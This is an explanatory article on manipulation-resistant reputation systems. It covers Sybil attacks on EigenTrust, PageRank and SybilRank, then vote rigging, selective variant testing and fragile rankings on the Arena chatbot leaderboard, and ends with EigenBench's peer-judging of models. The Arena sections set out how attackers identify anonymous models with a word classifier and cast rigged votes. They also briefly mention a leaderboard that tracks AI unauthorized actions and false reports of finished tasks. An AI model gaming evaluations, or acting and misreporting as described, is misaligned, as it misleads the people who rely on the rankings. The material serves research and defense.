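The simulated networks had about 100 peers, three of them pre-trusted. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected members, so they received many requests. Honest peers sent a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. A peer with several offers picked one at random, with better odds for peers with higher scores. Kamvar and colleagues had found that always choosing the highest score lets one peer supply nearly everything and gain still more trust.

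At first the malicious peers acted separately and sent only bad files. They then colluded in a ring, each rating the next one, which made almost no difference. When these peers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad if users ignored the scores and about 10% were bad if they used them. Honest mistakes accounted for much of that 10%.

Malicious peers did better when they sometimes sent good files, because this earned them real ratings. They did the most damage when half their files were good, which made 28% of downloads bad. In the most efficient attack, some peers sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to others that sent only bad ones. With about 500 good uploads, such a team got about 5,000 bad files downloaded, twice as many as peers that mixed good and bad files for the same effort. The honey pots that spammers build for search engines work the same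 way.

Kamvar and colleagues described the Sybil attack but didn't simulate it. EigenTrust gives peers with a score of zero a 10% chance of being chosen as the source of a download, so that newcomers can earn a score. An attacker can fill this group with thousands of identities, each of which sends one bad file and disappears. This spoils up to a tenth of downloads and leaves honest newcomers so outnumbered that they are almost never chosen. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each new user solve a CAPTCHA, such as reading distorted text. Ten years later, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues reported in *SoK*, a survey of defenses against Sybil attacks, that beating a CAPTCHA cost a fraction of a cent.

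Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, disputed the claim that EigenTrust withstands collusion. In Traupman's simulated marketplace, an attacker who exchanged positive ratings with one false identity gained measurably, and one with 50 false identities more than doubled their score. The two sets of simulations are compatible because the ring of accomplices sent only bad files and so had almost no trust to multiply, while Traupman's attackers also traded with real users.

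Traupman also objected that EigenTrust scores grow with the number of transactions. Because the method discards negative ratings, a user who cheats fairly often can keep raising their score by trading a lot. The pre-trusted peers also pose a risk, since false identities created by one of them had scores about nine times as high as those of identities created by anyone else.

### Copying the whole network

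Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no scoring formula can solve the problem of fake identities as long as scores don't depend on participants' names.

The proof works by copying the network. Suppose that Bob has the highest score in a network and Ann has a lower one. Ann creates a false identity for every member, including Bob, and has these identities rate one another exactly as the real members do. The network now consists of two identical halves with no ratings between them. A method that ignores names must give both halves the same scores, so the false Bob, which Ann controls, ties with the real one. Ann has matched the leader without receiving a new rating from anyone else.

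Altman and Tennenholtz's isomorphism axiom requires that names don't matter, which sounds like plain fairness. Simple vote counts satisfy it, as does PageRank with an unrestricted restart set. The attacker doesn't need to copy everyone. Loiseau (2016) notes in lecture slides, *Network Economics*, that a weaker form of the result still holds if the attacker may add only one false identity.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) uses the same trick to show how much of the total score an attacker can take. If the network consists of two identical halves, one of them must hold at least half of the total. Either half could be the attacker's, because a ranking method that isn't given any trusted members cannot tell which half came first. An attacker who makes nine copies of the network would get 90% of the total from any method that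 ignores names.

### Scores from one point of view

The proof doesn't apply to a method that scores everyone from the viewpoint of a particular member. Ann can create fake copies of Bob and everyone who rated him, but if the calculation starts from a real member, no chain of ratings leads to the copies unless an honest person rates one of them.

Loiseau's slides cover two methods of this kind. The first treats ratings as pipes of different widths and scores each member by the largest flow that can reach them from the starting member. Ann's false identities can't increase her score, because any flow that reaches them must first pass through the ratings that real people gave her. But she can still overtake someone ranked above her by redirecting her ratings to a false identity that nobody else trusts, which cuts off any flow that used to pass through her to that person.

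PathRank, the other method, ranks members by their distance from the starting member, as the Hajaj patent does for web pages. Ann can't raise her rank even by cutting others off, because anyone whose shortest path runs through her is already farther away than she is. But a single careless rating from someone close to the starting member puts her close too, regardless of how many other opinions there are. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) cites earlier work showing that both methods are worse than PageRank at telling good participants from bad ones when nobody cheats.

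*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) stayed closer to PageRank. A page's PageRank depends on how soon the surfer returns to it, and a page can shorten that time by linking to an accomplice that links straight back. Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed scoring a page by the probability that the surfer reaches it before the first jump. A page's own links can't raise this score, because they only affect where the surfer goes after reaching the page.

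In the four-page graph, page B raised its PageRank by moving its link from C to A. The new method gives B a score of 0.678 both before and after the change. B can still harm C, whose score falls from 0.872 to 0.770, because some of the surfers who reached C had come through B. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved that the harm is limited to the influence a page already had. By changing its own links, a page can never overtake one that scores at least twice as high.

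False identities can raise their owner's score only if the surfer can start from them, so they add nothing if it starts only from known or trusted pages. If they receive 1% of the restarts, they can add at most 0.01 to that score. An attacker with an enormous number of them could receive nearly all the restarts, reach a score close to 0.85 and push everyone else's towards zero.

Liu and colleagues started each surfer from the person who asks for the scores. They proved that an attacker's best strategy is then to withdraw all ratings of others and create no false identities. Under ordinary PageRank from one person's viewpoint, an attacker still gains by trading ratings with a single false identity. In simulations with strategic participants, their method distinguished trustworthy participants from untrustworthy ones better than PageRank or Hopcroft and Sheldon's method did. They assumed that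 no honest person ever rates a false identity.

This protection gives each observer a different ranking. That may suit someone choosing whom to trade with, but a search engine or a journal index has to show strangers the same list. Starting everyone's scores from one trusted member would produce a shared ranking, but that member and its neighbors would get scores that are far too high.

### How much fairness protection costs

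Farach-Colton and colleagues measured this trade-off by modeling it as a game between a spammer and a ranker. The spammer can create new pages for free, link them in any way, and take over any existing page at a cost, except the trusted ones. The ranker chooses the ranking method and which pages to guard, and guarded pages cost more to take over. A method's spam resistance is the highest ratio of cost to score that the ranker can force on the spammer. If it is 0.5, a spammer who wants 10% of the total score must pay at least 5% of what it would cost to take over every untrusted page.

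A method that gives scores only to trusted pages can't be spammed, but it is useless as a ranking. So Farach-Colton and colleagues also measured distortion, which is roughly how far a method's scores are from those of a random surfer who only follows links, on a web where that surfer can't get stuck. Ordinary PageRank has zero spam resistance and, on some graphs, high distortion. PageRank with a single trusted starting page has good spam resistance but high distortion on most graphs. At a damping factor of 0.85, the starting page gets at least 15% of the total score.

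Min-PPR calculates PageRank separately from each of several trusted pages, gives every page the lowest of its scores, and rescales the results. Each starting page has an inflated score only in its own calculation, so taking the minimum removes the inflation. For example, a page might score 0.05 from a nearby trusted page and 0.001 from a distant one, and would count as 0.001. The number of starting pages needs to grow only with the logarithm of the size of the web. Using k starting pages instead of one weakens the guarantee of spam resistance by a factor of about 3k.

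The guarantee also depends on the ranker guarding the right pages. An obscure page can be very valuable to a spammer if it is one of only a few that a trusted page links to. Min-PPR includes a formula for how much each page needs guarding.

*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018), another version of the paper, states that, to the researchers' knowledge, Google has never ranked search results by PageRank with an unrestricted restart set and has used Min-PPR instead. This agrees with the Google engineer who described PageRank in 2025 as a measure of distance from a known good source, although the paper doesn't say when or how long Google used Min-PPR.

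### Friendships that attackers can't make alone

Social networks offer another way to choose starting points and limit the damage, because a friendship needs the consent of both sides. An attacker can create a million accounts and connect them to one another freely, but none of them connects to the honest part of the network until a real person accepts a request. A friendship between an honest user and a false account is called an attack edge.

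Haifeng Yu and colleagues built the first defenses based on this idea, SybilGuard and SybilLimit. If attack edges are scarce, the false accounts are densely connected to one another but have few links to the rest of the network, so a surfer who starts from an honest user and moves from friend to friend will seldom reach them.

Conductance, the usual measure of a group's isolation, is the number of friendships leading out of the group divided by the sum of its members' friend counts. If 1,000 false accounts have 20 friends each and only 50 of those friendships are attack edges, the group's conductance is 50/20,000, or 0.0025. In a network where every group has high conductance, a surfer's location becomes nearly independent of the starting point within a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

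### SybilRank

SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues presented in 2012, reduces the computation this idea requires enough to run it on a whole social network. The operator picks trusted seeds, which are accounts that staff have checked, and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares. The calculation stops after a number of rounds close to the logarithm of the number of users. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

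In a network of 100,000 honest users with 20 friends each, the friend lists have two million entries. Suppose the seeds start with two million points between them. As the points spread, each account approaches 20 points, or one per friend. Each account's points are then divided by its number of friends, because otherwise popular users would rank above everyone else simply for being popular.

Each friendship then carries about one point in each direction per round. An attack edge placed at random leaks about one point per round to the false accounts, or about 17 points over the 17 rounds needed for a network of this size. A false account needs one point per friend to rank level with honest users, so even if each has only one friend, 17 points are enough for only 17 accounts. With 100 attack edges, about 1,700 false accounts can rank among the honest ones, whether the attacker has created 2,000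 or a million. In general, the bound on the number of false accounts that outrank honest users is proportional to the number of attack edges times the logarithm of the number of users.

SybilRank has to stop its calculation before many points reach the false accounts. If it continued, points would keep leaking until the false accounts, like the real ones, had one point for each friend, and the ranking would no longer separate the two. PageRank prevents this with jumps back to the restart set.

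The bound assumes that attack edges are placed at random. If there are ten seeds, each starts with 200,000 points, so a false account that befriends one of them receives nearly 10,000 points in the first round.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, where 14 full-time employees looked for fake accounts. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected because users had reported them. SybilRank made the inspectors' work far more productive, but the comparison doesn't show how many fake accounts SybilRank missed.

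### Honest groups that look like fakes

The defense assumes that honest users form one well-connected region. Alvisi and colleagues reviewed studies of real social networks, ran their own experiments, and concluded that honest users form many close-knit communities with rather loose connections between them.

Suppose the example network includes a community of 500 honest users in a remote area, with 20 friends each. Together they have only ten friendships with people outside the community. If none of them is a seed, about 170 points reach the community in 17 rounds. Its friend lists have 10,000 entries in total, so its members end up with less than 0.02 points per friend. Five hundred fake accounts with ten attack edges would score the same. A seed inside the community would solve the problem, but the operator first has to notice the community, as search engineers did with the Polish sites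 that seemed to be spam.

Alvisi and colleagues measured how well connected four real networks are. In a 2007 sample of about 63,000 Facebook users in New Orleans, the least connected large group had an estimated conductance of 0.02, meaning that two of every hundred friends its members had were outside the group. The values for the other three networks were between 0.016 and 0.048. Min-PPR's guarantee of low distortion also depends on connectivity, because it requires the surfer's position to quickly stop depending on the starting point. The survey by Alvisi and colleagues found evidence against Farach-Colton and colleagues' statement that real social networks are known to have this property.

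The survey also tested Ann's trick from Cheng and Friedman's proof. The attacker made an exact copy of the Facebook sample and sent real users about 817,000 friend requests, as many as there were friendships in the sample. When real users accepted 1% of the requests, the network's conductance fell from 0.02 to 0.005, which a defender could notice. When they accepted 10%, it stayed at 0.02, so no defense that looks for unusual bottlenecks could detect the copy.

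Other features of the network were even less useful for detecting the attacker. The distribution of friend counts would look normal even with no attack edges, because the copy has the same distribution. The share of people's friends who know one another fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 at the higher acceptance rate.

Alvisi and colleagues suggested that operators let each user request a list of, say, 100 accounts that are safe to deal with, rather than try to sort all users into honest and fake. The accounts would be ranked by PageRank computed from that user's position in the network. Users rarely need a longer list, and the computing time depends only on the list's length. People with few trusted contacts would get a list drawn from their own community, where these methods work best.

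### People who accept strangers

The number of attack edges a person can get depends on how readily real users accept requests from strangers. Koll and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users accepted about 20% of requests from fake accounts with which they had no friends in common. Two friends in common more than doubled the rate, and with more it rose to 70%. In another study they cite, carefully designed accounts had up to 90% of their requests accepted.

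If people accept 20% of friend requests, an attacker needs about five requests for each attack edge, and 50 to give a fake account ten real friends. SybilRank scores such an account like a real one, since it receives about one point for each real friend in every round. The bound of 17 fake accounts per attack edge still holds, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can give every account several edges. Studies of real attacks had already found that only about a quarter of fake accounts' friendships were with other fake accounts, so there was no dense region to detect. Alvisi and colleagues reported that, on the Chinese network Renren, crude attacks that the defenses weren't designed for could be devastating.

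Later defenses combined the friendship graph with other evidence. Koll and colleagues attacked three of them in simulations.

- Integro predicts which real users are likely to accept strangers and reduces the trust that passes through their friendships. But it also divides each account's trust by its number of friends, counting the weakened friendships for less, so an isolated fake account with many attack edges loses little.
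- VoteTrust counts how often others reject an account's friend requests. An attacker can avoid rejections by using some throwaway accounts to find people who accept strangers, and then sending requests from fresh accounts to those people and their friends.
- SybilFrame relies partly on classifiers that judge accounts and friendships by their features. In the original tests, these missed 32% of the fake accounts and 80% of the friendships that linked real and fake accounts.

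All three defenses either flagged many honest users or missed many fake accounts, even when Koll and colleagues assumed that acceptance started at 10% and never exceeded 50%. The test networks were small, with 4,039 Facebook users and 77,360 users of the technology site Slashdot. The researchers didn't have the data used to train the defenses' classifiers, so they used the error rates from the original papers. A company that trains its own classifiers on millions of known fakes might do better.

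### Defenses outside the graph

Companies that run social networks have that kind of data, and they don't depend on friendships alone. Many ask new users for a phone number or, in doubtful cases, an identity document. This brings back the outside authority that Douceur considered necessary, and makes a fake account cost at least as much as a phone number. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observed that many reputation systems also rely on keeping their algorithms secret or staying out of high-stakes uses. He proposed a system whose guarantees would hold without such measures.

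In 2021, Facebook described Deep Entity Classification, a system it uses to detect abusive accounts. The system classifies each account by the properties and behavior of the accounts around it, including friends of friends, which an attacker can't easily control. Facebook trained it on a small number of examples labeled by people and a much larger number labeled less precisely by automatic methods. Facebook estimated that the system reduced abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other methods had caught.

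## Vote rigging on the Arena chatbot leaderboard

Arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena before taking its present name. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count, and people may vote as often as they like. Arena knows much less about its voters than Facebook does about its accounts, which it can follow for months before deciding whether they are abusive. Consumers, investors and technology companies all treat Arena's rankings as a credible sign of quality, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026).

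### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If model i has the score R(i) and model j has the score R(j), the probability that a voter prefers i is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Arena's software finds the scores at which every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the win probabilities, so Arena fixes the score of one reference model and measures the others from there.

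As in PageRank, some support counts more than the rest, because beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. But the extra weight depends on the strength of the losing model, and all voters count equally.

The votes join the models into a graph, so a vote between two models can change the scores of others. Suppose voters have compared four models in only three pairings, with 100 votes for each pairing. A beat B 60 times, B and C won 50 times each, and D beat C 60 times. With B fixed at 1,000, C also scores 1,000, and A and D score 1,070 each, although nobody has compared A with D. If somebody now adds ten votes for B over C, C falls to 968, which lowers D to 1,039. A then leads D by 32 points, although none of the new votes involved either model.

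On the real leaderboard, each model has met many others, so one pairing matters much less. But the leading models have very close ratings. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2026, the first-ranked model won only 58% of its matches against the 20th. By the formula, that is a 56-point lead, or about three points per place if the models between them are evenly spaced.

### Rigged votes

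Someone who wants to vote for a particular model first has to recognize it. Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this is easy. Asking a model for its name often works, but Arena discards votes when a name appears in the answers. So the researchers collected many answers from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each model tended to use. For most models, it could tell the target's answers from the others' with more than 95% accuracy.

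They then used historical votes to simulate an attacker who always votes for the target, or always against it, and abstains when neither answer seems to come from the target. The simulated classifier was wrong 5% of the time. The table gives some results for models in the top five.

| Move | Votes the model already had | Rigged votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first to second | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
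| From second to first | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| From fourth to fifth | 19,307 | 163 | 10,000 |
| From fifth to first | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker has to submit about 65 prompts for every useful vote, because the target model seldom appears in a match. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can use the other matches too, by identifying both models in every match and voting in whichever way most helps the target against the model ranked one place above it. This works for the same reason that votes between B and C could separate A from D.

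Min and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, treating 90% of them as history and the rest as votes that honest users cast during the attack. A few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank, but an attacker who voted only in matches that included the target model needed more than 10,000 prompts to gain a single place. In one run, Microsoft's small model Phi-3-small rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one.

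The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable. Many of the models that Min and colleagues promoted were older and smaller, such as Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, so a few hundred votes may not be enough near the top of the leaderboard. In their test most favorable to the attacker, they also provided every model's name and the full voting history. A real attacker would have to guess the names and, because Arena releases only part of its votes, would probably have to work from the published scores. Min and colleagues designed a second version of the attack for someone who has only those scores.

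Both teams ran their attacks only in simulation and warned Arena in August and September 2024, months before publishing. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is only mildly reassuring, because a few hundred well-chosen votes from different accounts would look much like honest votes.

### What the defenses cost an attacker

Voting under many names is a Sybil attack, and Arena's defenses resemble those of social networks. When Yangsibo Huang and colleagues contacted Arena, it already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. It then began adding Google's reCAPTCHA and a login. The researchers, who included Arena developers, concluded that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive.

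How much a daily limit on prompts hinders vote rigging depends on the attack. Suppose each account may submit 50 prompts a day. Moving the second-ranked model to first by voting only on its own matches would then take 30 accounts a month. An attacker who needs 500 votes and can use every match could finish with the same 30 accounts in a day. Fake social network accounts once cost 2 to 10 cents each, and at that price 30 accounts would cost at most $3. Requiring a phone number to log in would raise the price, but it would still be small for a company whose product is on the leaderboard. The limits therefore mainly stop crude attacks, and stopping others depends on Arena noticing accounts that vote strangely.

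More honest votes also help, because each rigged vote then changes the scores less. They don't help much when two models have nearly equal scores, since a tiny change in score is enough to swap their ranks.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on a few votes when nobody has cheated. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove from a data set to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the scores. The method can miss a vulnerable ranking, but every change it reports is real because the scores are recomputed.

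In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In those two votes, the second-ranked model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

Upsets matter so much because a vote moves a score in proportion to how far the result is from the expected one. A model that leads its opponent by 300 points should win 85% of the time. A win raises its score by 0.15 of a unit, and a loss lowers it by 0.85, nearly six times as much. Votes that result from a misread answer, a wrong click or unusual taste therefore have the most effect when they go against a strong model.

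The researchers ran the same test on other rankings.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

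A fragile ranking usually means that the top two are almost level, and it isn't evidence of rigging. Basketball has no anonymous voters, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 could change its leader. MT-bench's ranking was much sturdier, perhaps because the benchmark uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, which may be further apart than the leaders of a crowded field.

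These are worst cases, since somebody had to search for the two votes, and losing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The result also concerns removing votes that Arena had already collected, while an attacker adds new ones. Fragility does make an attack easier, because two forged upsets of the same kind would roughly undo the removal of the two real ones. But fragility and vote rigging need different remedies. Logins and bot detection do nothing for a near tie, and the natural response is to report it as a tie. Jenny Huang and colleagues also suggest asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones. Ranking by confidence intervals, which Arena has also done, helped less than one might hope, because in some of the data sets a model still lost sole possession of first place when a small share of the votes was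 removed.

### Many entries from one company

A company can also gain from chance without voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena matches involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than competing models.

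"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that companies could enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the one they liked best. In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 of these private variants on the main leaderboard. Google had ten in the first three months of the year. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

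A company that enters many variants of a model and keeps the best score selects partly for luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine between them.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but the critics' point is that a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. The two sides mainly disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and estimated a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the original simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. Its own simulation,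 which used real voting data and identical models, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Arena's figure of 11 points is about right for identical copies. After 3,000 matches against equal opponents, a score is typically off by about 6 points by chance, and the best of 50 copies would be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the best would be about 25 points too high. Arena calls the effect minimal, but the leaders are three points apart, so 11 points amount to nearly four places. The gain fades as new votes arrive, because the lucky results make up a smaller share of the total.

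Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. For variants that really differ, this is reasonable if the one voters like best is also the best in use, but the Llama 4 release gave a reason to doubt that. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had actually released. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, also found Arena's first response to the paper disappointing. He thought the policy encouraged companies to game the ranking, and that the unpublished scores would have shown the public how well each company was doing.

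Singh and colleagues also objected to who received the data. Companies whose models take part in a match can collect the users' prompts, and they estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts. In an experiment, they trained models on a fixed amount of data and raised Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed little benefit. Arena answered that the result doesn't apply to the leaderboard because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard, which makes the result harder to dismiss, though the experiment didn't test the models on Arena itself.

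Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper gave open models only 8.8% of the matches, when the official figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Models with publicly downloadable weights, such as Llama, had another 29.7% by the paper's count, which brings the total to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied having an unstated policy. It pointed to rules from March 2024 in which LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, described anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had left this unclear.

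### What Arena changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now states that companies may test several variants. A privately tested model carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had dropped without notice.

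Arena did not adopt the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins, but a company can still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its result private. The researchers had also suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena did not set a fixed limit.

Companies could still game the leaderboard if secret tests were banned. Hays and colleagues proved that a company can gain by openly entering several copies of one model, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. Their proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so the gain comes from chance alone.

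The proposed remedy is to make each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that order, all the models concerned get the lowest of their scores. If Cohere had entered its two identical copies under this rule, it could only have guessed which would score higher. With a right guess, the better copy would have kept its score of 1,069, and with a wrong one, both would have dropped to 1,052. On average its best copy would have scored about 1,060, the same as one copy on its own. Entering copies could still bring some gain under this rule, but the possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate.

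### Owners and customers

Arena is now a company, with Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) that it raised $200 million more in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures.

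Arena publishes its ranking for free and earns its income by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put that income at $100 million a year in June and wrote that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard. The companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, though this doesn't show that any of them gets a better position. Outsiders can check the scoring method because Arena has published the code, but they can't check everything because it publishes only some of the votes.

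In March 2026 Arena also began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into matches, and it has counted those votes since May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Although no one had rigged these votes, they were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry calculation to account for each bias.

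Two newer leaderboards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, from June 2026, ranks models on how well they carry out tasks, using signs of success or failure such as whether users download the resulting files or have to repeat a request. The Alignment Index, from October, tracks unauthorized actions, false attributions and false reports that a task is finished. Ballot stuffing doesn't work the same way on these leaderboards, but their definitions can favor the wrong models. Until the end of September, Agent Arena's score for following corrections measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned nothing. In October, Arena also replaced its simple rules for deciding whether a failed computer command was the model's fault with a model judge.

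## Language models that rank one another on values

Language models can replace the human voters behind a leaderboard by judging one another. EigenBench, a method from Cornell University, uses their judgments to measure how well models live up to values such as kindness, which have no answer key. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) described the method in *EigenBench* and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They credit the idea to a blog post on "eigenmorality" by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They combine the judgments with EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues designed for file-sharing networks.

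Asking models to rate their own values gives different results from having them judge one another. Chang and colleagues had eight models rate their own kindness from 1 to 7. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, but ranked third when the models judged one another's answers. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself 6.5 and ranked last.

### From answers to a trust table

EigenBench needs at least three models, a set of scenarios and a written list of values, which Chang and colleagues call a constitution. Their constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, one of which is to prefer the response that "considers impacts on all potentially affected parties". Most of their scenarios are questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit.

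In each round, two models respond to a scenario and a judge, which is also one of the models, compares the answers. One example in Chang and colleagues' conference slides is the question "How do you think humans will become extinct?" DeepSeek v3 answered with a joke about people tripping over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 answered that extinction wasn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, as judge, preferred Grok's answer because it showed more compassion. The answering models aren't told the criteria or that they will be judged, and the judge isn't told which model wrote each answer.

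The judge first comments on each answer separately, then compares the two in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, the comparison counts as a tie. Commenting first makes judges more consistent. GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs without this step and 24% with it.

Chang and colleagues then fit the comparisons to a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Each model has a single strength on Arena, but in EigenBench its strength depends on the judge. Each model has a "disposition", a list of numbers describing its answers, and each judge has a "lens", a list of the same length describing what it values. The strength of model j according to judge i, written s(i,j), is *e* raised to the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists.

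For example, suppose the first number stands for warmth and the second for frankness. A warm model has the disposition (1, 0), a frank one (0, 1), and a judge who cares only about warmth has the lens (1, 0). To this judge, the warm model has a strength of 2.72 and the frank one a strength of 1, so the warm model wins 73% of the time. A judge with the lens (0, 1) has the opposite preference. In practice the numbers have no such labels, because the software finds the lists that best predict the judgments. Two numbers worked nearly as well as longer lists for small sets of models, but with 37 models the predictions kept improving up to about 30 numbers.

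Ties aside, the trust that judge i places in model j is

T(i,j) = s(i,j) / [sum over all models k of s(i,k)].

Each entry in the table is the chance that the judge would pick model j's answer as the best. EigenTrust then combines the rows into one score per model, weighting each judge by its own score. Chang and colleagues compare this to a rotating judgeship, in which each judge picks the model that answered best as the next judge. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge, like the share of time the random surfer spends on a page. For display, a model with an average score gets 1,500 points and one with twice the average gets 1,620.

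The result describes typical behavior, so a model with a high score could still fail badly in rare situations. The result also depends on the scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet led Grok 4 on kindness by 62 points on AskReddit questions, but Grok 4 led by 99 points on prompts that volunteers had written for an AI assistant.

### Whether kind models are good judges of kindness

Giving more weight to high-scoring judges makes sense only if models that show a value also recognize it better in others. Chang and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that it may not hold for some traits, such as being plainspoken. A long-winded model may recognize plain speech well. Chang and colleagues also note that what one person calls "kind", another may call "fawning".

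In a file-sharing network, a peer can open a file to find out whether it is damaged. EigenBench has only opinions to go on, and its weighting can amplify a shared opinion whether or not it is right. Suppose that four models take kindness to mean warmth and four take it to mean frankness. The warm models give 20% of their trust to the frank ones, and the frank models give 40% of theirs to the warm ones. If all judges counted equally, the warm camp would get 60% of the total. With EigenTrust, a camp's share is a/(a + b), where a is the share of the other camp's trust that it receives and b is the share of its own trust that it gives to the other camp. The warm camp therefore gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. It gains because it gives the other camp a smaller share of its trust than it receives in return.

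### A test with an answer key

Chang and colleagues checked EigenBench against known facts by applying it to GPQA, a set of 448 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order, a Kendall's tau of about 0.77 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A random ranking would do this well about once in a million tries.

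The method was much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering the strong ones. It put the nine best models in its top nine places, but not in the right order.

| Model | GPQA score | True rank | EigenBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 5 | 4 |
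| DeepSeek V3 | 68.4% | 6 | 6 |
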